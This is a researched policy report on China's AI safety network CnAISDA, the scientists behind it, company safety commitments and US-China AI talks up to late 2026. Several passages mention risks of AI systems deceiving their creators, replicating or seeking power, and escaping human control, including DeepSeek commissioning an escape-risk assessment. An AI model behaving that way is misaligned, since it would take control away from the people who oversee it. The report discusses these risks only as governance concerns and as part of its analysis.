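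In October Anthropic published a report calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk, largely because people can freely download and modify it, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But a month later, Zhipu's own employees made a similar argument about open weights in general.

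More companies followed in the autumn. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. The card was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent tests for frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot, which had signed neither pledge, reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

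These steps came too late to be included in the summer index and the SemiAnalysis count, so both are somewhat out of date. Tencent's and DeepSeek's tests address the kind of risk that earlier Chinese disclosures had mostly ignored, although neither company is known to have said what result would have stopped a release. Moonshot's decision is the strongest evidence of concern, because customers also pay for a model's hacking skills to defend their own systems, and the company gave up some of what they would pay for. Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret, since a company can also keep its best model closed to charge for it.

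## The China AI Safety and Development Association

CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but CnAISDA does not test models itself. Its job is to represent China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes, and researchers who looked for its staff and budget in 2025 found neither. It is therefore poor evidence that China was doing much about catastrophic risk, but better evidence that influential people in China worry about it, because some of the scientists who built CnAISDA had been warning of human extinction for years.

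### The scientists and advisers

Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build CnAISDA. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a regular speaker at the United Nations.

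Zeng was the first of the four to sign a warning about extinction. In May 2023 the *Statement on AI Risk*, from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Zeng and two Tsinghua professors, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, as the Chinese signatories at the statement's release. Yao, Xue and Fu were not among them. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng also signed a call to pause giant AI experiments and told the UN Security Council that people had not given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind".

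All four have taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that Yao and Zhang started in October 2023 with the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Each meeting ends with a joint statement. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes the first four, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

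| Meeting | Main point of the statement | Signatories among the four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Countries must coordinate to stop uncontrolled frontier AI development | Yao, Zeng |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that replicates, improves itself or seeks power on its own, deceives its creators, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng |
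| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good; countries need emergency agreements and developers must give assurances of safety | Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some current AI systems already undermine human control; states need red lines they can verify | At least Yao, Xue and Fu |
| London, 2026 | Countries must act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | At least Yao |

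Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research also signed the Beijing statement. Nine months later, ByteDance's cloud business and Zhipu joined the Chinese company commitments, which have no red lines. According to the organisers, the senior Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but officials risk very little by doing so at a private meeting.

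The London statement was more about the near future. Yao and the other signatories predicted that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They treated loss of control as one of the broader challenges still to come.

The advisers held these views before CnAISDA existed, so they did not adopt them to get a place in it. They have also expressed them inside China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue chaired the advisory body that published the science ministry's 2021 norms on keeping AI under human control. In 2024 Xue and Yao co-wrote an article in *Science*, with others, on the irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI.

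All this suggests that the four mean what they say and are not just repeating an official line to foreigners. But they speak only for themselves, not for the Chinese leadership. Singer and colleagues note that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally party officials, so the leadership evidently tolerates such warnings from prominent academics. It could do so without sharing their fears, because the warnings make these academics welcome abroad.

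### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023, giving the Chinese advisers a model to copy. The idea of a Chinese institute came up publicly in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to remarks by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. A month later, the party's call for an AI *anquan* supervision system raised hopes further.

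Several groups then tried to become China's AI safety institute. One launched in Shanghai in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which Zeng directs, followed in September. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to the foreign institutes. Stanford DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) mentions a website from the same month that used the Chinese name CnAISDA later adopted but listed no people or organisations behind it.

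Months passed without an official announcement. DigiChina reports speculation that the delay was due to bureaucratic friction, foreign organisers who wanted to keep China out, or Chinese officials who feared the embarrassment of creating an institute that nobody invited. The reason remains unclear. The rivalry shows that Chinese institutions wanted the position, though they may have wanted the status and foreign contacts as much as a chance to reduce risk.

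The government seems to have avoided choosing a winner. CnAISDA's website was online by 6 February 2025, and the network held its launch five days later as an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group became a member. Zeng was still included, because the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor, joined.

China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to the summit as Xi's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* notes that he outranked the vice-minister sent to Bletchley. But scholars launched CnAISDA. Xue chaired the event and presented the network as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

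In I-AIIG's account of the speeches, the Chinese speakers said little about catastrophe. A law professor described plans for AI legislation, the head of an MIIT laboratory talked about AI in farming and medicine, and a CAICT vice-president went through China's standards. Yao mentioned "many risks and challenges" and praised DeepSeek. The explicit warnings about losing control of AI came from two foreign guests, Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The account is a short news report that may leave out a lot, and Yao had said far more alarming things elsewhere, but it does show what I-AIIG, one of the organisers, chose to publish about the launch.

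### Members and government backing

CnAISDA has eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- BAAI
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

People from the first six of these had signed the Venice statement five months before the launch. CAICT and CCID, whose staff do not appear among the signatories, both belong to the industry ministry, MIIT. So most of CnAISDA grew out of the circle of scientists who had been meeting Western colleagues.

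CCID's membership most surprised Singer and colleagues. It had played little part in international discussions of AI policy. CCID provides research and services to the government, coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and works with the military industry. They suggest that CCID could be there to provide administrative support, or to speak for development in a group full of people who worry about safety.

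CnAISDA is centred on Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number and where Yao, Xue and Fu all work. Tsinghua has trained much of China's technical elite and has long had close ties to foreign universities, so it was an obvious choice for a body that has to talk to both ministers and foreigners. But CnAISDA has no publicly named leader. At the launch, its website listed ten experts without their roles, and DigiChina found no director. The website did not list Fu, although she has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson.

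The government's role is only a little clearer. Fu and I-AIIG both wrote in February 2025 that CnAISDA had government support. According to Concordia AI, the first official to confirm this publicly was Huo Fupeng, at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai that July. Huo runs an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that this agency might be behind CnAISDA. Huo's appearance is consistent with that guess but doesn't prove it, and "support" could mean anything from funding to permission.

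### CnAISDA and the British institute

CnAISDA has the same diplomatic role as other countries' AI safety institutes, and Fu has called it their equivalent. But a comparison with the British institute shows few other similarities.

| | CnAISDA | British institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Network of eight existing institutions | New government body |
| Staff | No dedicated staff found in 2025 | More than 100 full-time |
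| Budget | None of its own found in 2025 | About £50 million a year |
| Testing | Left to members | Tests frontier models itself, for example for help with cyberattacks or biology |
| Research | Left to members | Has its own programme |
| Talks with foreign institutes | Main function | One function among several |

CnAISDA's members have plenty of staff and money, so it can draw on more than the table shows. Some members test models for catastrophic risks, and Chinese scientists now have an official channel for exchanging methods with the British institute. But CnAISDA has no known authority over its members or over companies. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that an unreleased model crossed one of the lab's red lines, CnAISDA could tell foreign institutes but could not make the developer delay the release.

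Fu explained this structure in Paris when asked why China had no AI safety institute. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she said that many Chinese departments, institutions and companies already work on AI safety, and that a network lets all of them take part. Singer and colleagues add that the network spares the government from picking a favourite and keeps its regulatory options open. Geopolitechs is more critical, describing CnAISDA as "not even a concrete organization". It suggests that Chinese institutions lack unified leadership on AI safety, and that the government either has not decided on its approach or prefers to leave things as they are.

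These explanations are compatible, since an undecided government has good reason to keep its options open. The network form is not in itself a sign of bad faith, because Canada, France and India chose it too. CnAISDA compares well with the French and Indian institutes in one respect, since neither country discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control when it announced its institute in January 2025.

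### The founding initiative

At the launch, CnAISDA shared a six-point initiative on international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in Chinese and English. Much of it repeats Chinese diplomatic positions, including that the United Nations should be the central forum for consultation, with safety institutes in a supporting role, and that leading AI countries should help developing ones with infrastructure and testing platforms. Other points concern the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, the sharing of standards, and an international panel of experts to identify risks.

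In the English version of Point 3, which covers catastrophic risk, CnAISDA wants scientists and governments to agree on red lines and proposes "early warning thresholds" for any AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. The Chinese version proposes early warning (预警) of such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. Experts could give these warnings case by case, without fixing a level in advance, so the English proposal is somewhat more specific.

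Both versions, however, mention catastrophic or existential risks (灾难性或生存性风险), so CnAISDA did not add the phrase just for foreign readers. The wording is plainer than what TC260 had used five months earlier in Framework 1.0.

Neither version of the initiative gives a numerical threshold, names a dangerous capability or makes anyone responsible for issuing warnings. The founding document only proposes that others set early warning thresholds, although AI Frontiers writes that the document "establishes" them.

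The wording probably came from the scientists rather than the foreign ministry. The Beijing dialogue was about red lines, and the Venice programme had sessions on early warning thresholds and AI safety institutes. But the Venice statement, published in the magazine Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, was much stricter. It said frontier developers should demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. It also suggested that countries could make market access conditional on meeting global standards.

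That would have required substantial work from DeepSeek and Alibaba. CnAISDA's initiative contains no requests to any particular company, although Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng had all signed in Venice. Two months earlier, CAICT had similarly left out the promise to withhold a dangerous model when it adapted the Seoul Commitments. The advisers may have decided that they needed a modest text to get official support, but there is no public record of how they drafted it.

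In one sentence of point 1, CnAISDA says it wants the international community to know about the most advanced AI systems that may exist, and to be able to stop the spread and operation of dangerous models. This would demand more of governments than anything in point 3. Countries would have to tell each other about models still in the laboratory, and they would need some way to stop a company abroad from running a dangerous model or publishing its weights. CnAISDA does not explain how any of this would work, and the Chinese government has not proposed it in the framework or in Xi's initiative.

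### Signs of a foreign audience

CnAISDA launched in Paris with a website only in English. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that the site still had no Chinese version. DigiChina had found only a few mentions of the network on Chinese social media just before the launch. An organisation that wanted to change how Chinese developers work would presumably want to provide information about itself in Chinese.

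The name is a weaker sign. "Safety" comes before "development" in English, but "development" comes first in the Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be a way to stress safety abroad while keeping development first at home. But the founders may simply not have settled on an English name. I-AIIG's English report on the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" further down. Fu called the organisation a "Network", the literal translation, instead of an "Association".

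CnAISDA exists to talk to foreigners, so it offers only limited evidence about policy at home, though this does not make its members insincere. AI Frontiers argues that a more domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that China's leadership cares about risks from frontier AI.

### Fu Ying on cooperation and open models

Fu made the public case for CnAISDA in Paris and in a newspaper column. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) describes two levels of Chinese concern about AI, present applications and future risks, and adds geopolitics as a third. She recalls a 2019 discussion in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. She told him that people could keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together, but that if the two countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely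 to gain the upper hand".

She also argues that the countries complement each other, since American companies lead in cutting-edge models and China leads in applying AI to the real economy. But she blames "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" for poisoning the atmosphere, and concedes that few people see much promise in cooperation. *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, Zhao's South China Morning Post report on her appearance, describes her view of the prospects as bleak.

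This is the closest anyone connected with CnAISDA came to offering cooperation in its first weeks, though it falls well short of an offer. Fu proposes no joint test, hotline or exchange of information, so an American official who wanted to accept would have had to work out what the cooperation would involve. She writes as a retired official, and her column complains about American policy as much as it invites cooperation. The complaint had some basis, since Washington had restricted chip exports and the institutes' network had left China out.

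Fu disagreed with Bengio, a fellow panellist, about open-source models. She acknowledged that they carry risks, but argued that they let people find and fix vulnerabilities sooner. She also said that open source suits what she called the Chinese belief in developing AI for people's benefit, and that she was more worried about the opacity of some large companies' models. Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models, though he agreed, in Fu's account, that their openness makes problems easier to find.

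Fu and Bengio were partly talking about different dangers. Fu's argument works well for accidental flaws, because outsiders can spot a fault in an open model and its developer can correct the next version. But someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it, for example to get help with pathogens, has no reason to install the correction, so Bengio's argument is stronger on catastrophic misuse. Fu's position also suited Chinese companies, which had built their international reputation on open models. His position is hard to reconcile with CnAISDA's own call for ways to stop the spread of dangerous models, which would surely have to include open ones.

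### What CnAISDA has done since

CnAISDA's next major public activity came five months later. Singer and colleagues had named the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of its influence. They wanted to see how seriously top Chinese leaders would engage with frontier safety, and whether concrete commitments would follow.

CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary there, the first in the conference's history to focus explicitly on AI safety. It attracted Bengio, Yao, Xue, a vice-mayor of Shanghai and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate well known for his warnings about AI risk. The main product was the revised set of company commitments, which still contained no red lines. At the opening ceremony Premier Li Qiang said that people should always control AI, but Concordia AI found the speech very similar to the previous year's. CnAISDA had shown that it could organise a prominent event, but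 there was little evidence that it could change policy.

Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, gave the most interesting Chinese warning that week, in a different session. He argued that once AI controls its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI notes that Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. What he told the Politburo is not public, but his speech shows that someone the leadership had chosen to hear from shared a worry previously associated with a fairly small group.

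Hinton also met a vice-minister of science and Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. The official summaries mention safety but do not specify the risks discussed. Yao was promoting the host city. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports his view that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance.

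In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that the world AI cooperation organisation, which Li had proposed at the conference, would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for international engagement. This had not happened by July 2026, when CnAISDA still described itself as representing China in exchanges with foreign institutes.

The association's event at the 2026 conference was a closed-door meeting on the evening of 18 July with more than 70 participants. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that the participants included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. Yao named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" (presumably the weakening of people's own thinking) as three main risks of frontier AI. He also presented Tsinghua's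 work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced a scale for grading how mature an AI system's safety is.

The programme was more technical than the one in Paris. Participants discussed how to evaluate models and whether countries could recognise each other's standards, questions that have to be addressed before any joint testing. I-AIIG also wrote that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", a broader role than the one Xue described at the launch. But the research in the programme was its members' work, and CnAISDA does not appear to have published any evaluations or research reports of its own. I-AIIG mentions no CnAISDA staff or budget in its account.

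Foreign institutes had already dealt with Chinese organisations without CnAISDA's help. The British institute had contacted some of them, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on testing models for weaknesses. CnAISDA has brought together more people from these institutes and organisations, but this does not yet seem to have led to a joint test or formal agreement with a foreign institute.

The advisers have had more success as individuals. In 2026 Xue and Zeng spoke at an event on existential risk convened by the American senator Bernie Sanders. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG, they and the two Western speakers, Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, agreed that AI could plausibly escape human control. Zeng took part as head of Beijing-AISI, which had failed to join CnAISDA.

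## How the United States responded

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI in May 2024, four months before TC260 released Framework 1.0. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The criticism that the United States failed to engage can therefore only apply to the period between these events. It applies best to 2025, when the Trump administration held no known talks with China on AI risk and blacklisted one of CnAISDA's eight members.

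### The order of events

| Date | Chinese initiative | American or joint step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | – | Talks on AI risk in Geneva |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Officials on both sides hint at a second round |
| November 2024 | – | Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons; the AI safety institutes' network starts work without China |
| December 2024 | Company commitments | – |
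| February 2025 | CnAISDA | Vice-President Vance's speech in Paris |
| March 2025 | – | Export restrictions on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| July 2025 | Revised company commitments | AI Action Plan |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | – |
| May 2026 | – | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI talks in New York; agreement on an incident channel in Washington |
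| November 2026 | – | New limits on chip exports; Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

Few of the American steps were responses to the Chinese documents, and the three Chinese initiatives differed in how far a foreign government could respond to them. TC260 wrote its framework mostly for Chinese developers and regulators, and CAICT wrote the commitments for Chinese companies. American officials could have praised either text or asked the drafters about it, but neither offered anything for them to accept or refuse. CnAISDA existed to talk to foreign institutes, so ignoring it is much closer to declining an invitation.

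### Contacts under Biden

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the Geneva talks as one of several signs that the two governments could work together on AI. Another was the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

That agreement is the most specific joint statement by the two countries' leaders about a catastrophic use of AI. It excluded AI from one particular decision, whereas the Bletchley Declaration had only described risks. But Biden and Xi gave neither side a way to check that the other was complying. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a commitment, and point out that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch.

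TC260's Framework 1.0 came out two months before the agreement between Biden and Xi, but does not seem to have influenced it. The framework's entry on nuclear weapons is about amateurs who might build one with AI's help, while Biden and Xi were discussing their own countries' arsenals.

In 2024 China had also co-sponsored an American-led United Nations General Assembly resolution on safe AI for sustainable development. It was easier to agree on than the nuclear statement because both countries want AI to support development and the resolution did not require any country to give up weapons or AI models.

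Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for common ground in the two countries' documents. They collected 44 government and company texts in April 2024, read them in the original languages and coded passages by the risk or governance approach they discussed. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They found at least moderate overlap in every major risk category except privacy.

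This finding supports the argument that the two countries shared some worries, and it doesn't depend on the three initiatives, which all came later. It also makes the initiatives less important to the story, because American officials already had grounds for a conversation before TC260 published anything. However, the overlap was strong on how much users can find out about an AI system, which has little to do with catastrophe. The method was also fairly loose. It used about twice as many Chinese texts as American ones, and the researchers settled disagreements by discussion without formally measuring how often their coding agreed.

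The international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, without any Chinese institution. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in The Wire China, list this among the decisions that weakened the prospects for cooperation. At the time, China had several rival candidates and no official institute, so there was no obvious organisation to invite. That reason no longer applied after February 2025, when CnAISDA presented itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, but the network does not appear to have admitted it since. The United States helped found the network, but the other members share responsibility for China's absence.

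### From the Paris summit to the AI Action Plan

Vice-President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, the day CnAISDA launched. Siddiqui and colleagues quote him as saying, "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." Vance was addressing the whole summit, not answering CnAISDA, but the timing was bad for a favourable American response to an organisation with "safety" in its name.

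Six weeks later, the US Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) to its Entity List, citing military reasons. American suppliers need a licence to sell certain goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the list. The listing did not forbid anyone to talk to BAAI, and the export rules do not cover published research. But an American laboratory would have had to consult its lawyers before sharing an unpublished test for dangerous capabilities, and many laboratories would presumably have decided not to share one.

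Restricting BAAI was unfortunate for safety, since its people had signed the Venice statement on AI safety and it had tested models together with Singapore. The Commerce Department also housed the American AI safety institute, so it should have been CnAISDA's natural contact, but it had now restricted one of CnAISDA's members. These facts don't show that the military concerns were wrong, since an organisation can do useful safety research and still help an army.

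The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, just as the World AI Conference was meeting in Shanghai. It proposed removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data centre construction and discouraging state laws on AI. As Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note, the plan also raises two complaints about China: political censorship in Chinese models, and Chinese companies' influence on international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Neither complaint concerns catastrophic risk, though both had some basis. The filing regime, for example, does test models for political content.

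Siddiqui and colleagues found more continuity between the two American administrations than their speeches suggest. Controls on chip exports began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. Both administrations also remained somewhat willing to talk to the Chinese government when it mattered, Trump's through the Treasury. The most notable change was that Trump's officials avoided the word "safety". If that is right, the language of 2025 deserves the attention its critics give it, but it cannot explain the chip controls that Trump inherited from Biden.

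### Who spread the story of a race

Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the idea of China racing towards superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In Transformer, Liu traces the idea to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon found the idea useful. In 2018, when the Senate questioned him about a data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Palantir and Scale AI cited China in arguing for more military spending on AI, and both won large defence contracts.

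Opponents of safety rules also used the story. In 2024 a campaign website backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan. Liu also cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

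But some people who spread the story did not want looser rules. Liu describes Biden officials who feared that whichever country built AGI first would dominate permanently, and who restricted chip exports partly for that reason. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wanted a group of allied countries to stay ahead of China. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would give the United States time to make advanced AI safe before anyone else caught up. These people took catastrophic risk seriously and thought it was a reason to race. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the think tanks that seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

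Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner that a lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They also argue that racing shortens the time available for safety research and encourages secrecy, so it uses up some of the lead it is supposed to create. This seems right as a criticism of the policy. It also means the disagreement is partly about how to reduce catastrophic risk, not only about whether to worry about it.

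### Whether China was racing

The case that China was not racing to AGI rests mostly on what its government has published and how it has spent its money. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is meant to spread AI through industry to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 has only a cautious line about exploring ways to develop general AI. The economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need.

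Liu acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but notes that their companies invest far less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Chinese intentions are less clear from this. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Liu that relying entirely on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. On this account, China stays out of the race partly because it lacks these resources, and might join if it got the chips. A public plan would also omit any secret programme, though one large enough to compete with the American companies would be hard to hide.

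This evidence is also less useful against the rhetoric of 2025, because officials under Trump went on talking about a race but changed what it meant to win. Several of them doubted that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". China was competing in that race, since its companies were giving away capable models and foreign developers were building on them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves say that Chinese open models had set the standard for others. They therefore have a good answer to the fear of a Chinese AGI project, which mattered most under Biden, but a weaker one to the Trump administration's version of the race.

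### How the story could block cooperation

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's first mechanism depends on what American policymakers believe about China. Companies told them that China had little intention of regulating AI and hardly discussed its risks. Policymakers who believed this would see no point in talks and would expect American restraint to benefit a reckless rival. The claim was false in general, because China regulates chatbot releases more strictly than the United States does. It was closer to the truth on catastrophic risk, for which Chinese law required no tests.

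The idea of an AI race with China can also make contact with Chinese experts politically damaging. When Bernie Sanders invited Xue Lan and Zeng Yi to speak about existential risk in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

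A participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai told Samm Sacks that the story of an AI race can weaken people in China who want stricter rules. A Chinese official who hears that the United States means to dominate has a good reason to put speed first. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story takes hold, which could make the story true.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin, consisting mainly of one remark at a meeting and the reaction to one event in Washington. In neither case did officials cancel talks or refuse a Chinese offer because of the race story. The reaction to Sanders, including Bessent's post, is also less discouraging than it looks, because in the same period the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American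 side.

### Engagement, Chinese reluctance and other causes of distrust

The United States did engage with China in 2024, in Geneva, at the United Nations and in the nuclear statement. That does little to excuse its response in 2025, when China had for the first time named an organisation for talks about AI safety and no American official is known to have taken up the offer.

China also did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks. Siddiqui and colleagues read this as a sign that the Bletchley consensus was limited. Not joining one statement is weak evidence that a government is unwilling to talk, since it may object to the wording or the other signatories. But critics of the United States rely on similar evidence when they cite Vance's speech. It is also unclear which side let the second round of the Geneva talks lapse.

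Other causes of distrust included chip controls, military rivalry, trade disputes, censorship in Chinese models and China's role in surveillance technology.

Critics of race rhetoric can answer that some of these causes are not separate from it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly to protect an American lead in AGI. If so, race rhetoric contributed to the controls, which then soured the talks. But the controls also had ordinary military purposes, and it is hard to say how much weaker they would have been without the fear of Chinese AGI. The Trump administration later loosened the controls several times and let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government was not consistently racing.

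### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They met while race rhetoric continued, which suggests that the rhetoric was not what had kept the two governments apart. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, credits the first two meetings jointly with an agreement to improve communication on AI risks and new arrangements for trade and investment. The May meeting is best known for producing a Board of Trade, and most of what the two sides agreed on AI dates from September.

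Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held preparatory talks in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that they had focused on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). The Chinese side called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive (Xinhua, in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). The Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier, so the ministry presumably meant the first in a new series, which economic officials now led.

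The most concrete proposal came from the American side. Bessent said the United States had suggested a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. This does not fit well with the view that China is willing to cooperate but the United States is too focused on racing to listen.

Trump sounded quite different in public. Two days before the summit, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that AI must always remain under human control. Xi did not ask for any particular rule, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but nothing Xi said that day supports Trump's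 claim that China wanted to leave AI alone.

### What the two sides agreed in Washington

Accounts of the September summit differ on whether it produced anything on AI.

| Who | When | What they said about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jamieson Greer, US Trade Representative | As the summit ended | There were "no specific new AI developments" |
| White House | 25 September | The two countries had set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and would establish a channel for incidents |
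| China's foreign ministry | 26 September | The two sides would set up a communication mechanism for incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November |
| Bessent | 10 November | The two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents |

Mills (2026) quotes Greer's remark in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* and reports only an agreement to continue the dialogue and discuss a notification mechanism. The White House announced the channel on Friday 25 September, and Beijing did not comment at first, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). By Saturday the Chinese foreign ministry had confirmed the channel in a one-page statement, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

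The accounts can mostly be reconciled. Bessent had proposed the mechanism in New York before the leaders met, so Greer could truthfully say that the leaders' meeting had added nothing specific. The two governments' statements deserve more weight than the earlier report on whether they agreed to set up a channel or only to discuss one, because each government confirmed the plan in its own name. So they agreed in September to create a channel, but did not announce that one was working.

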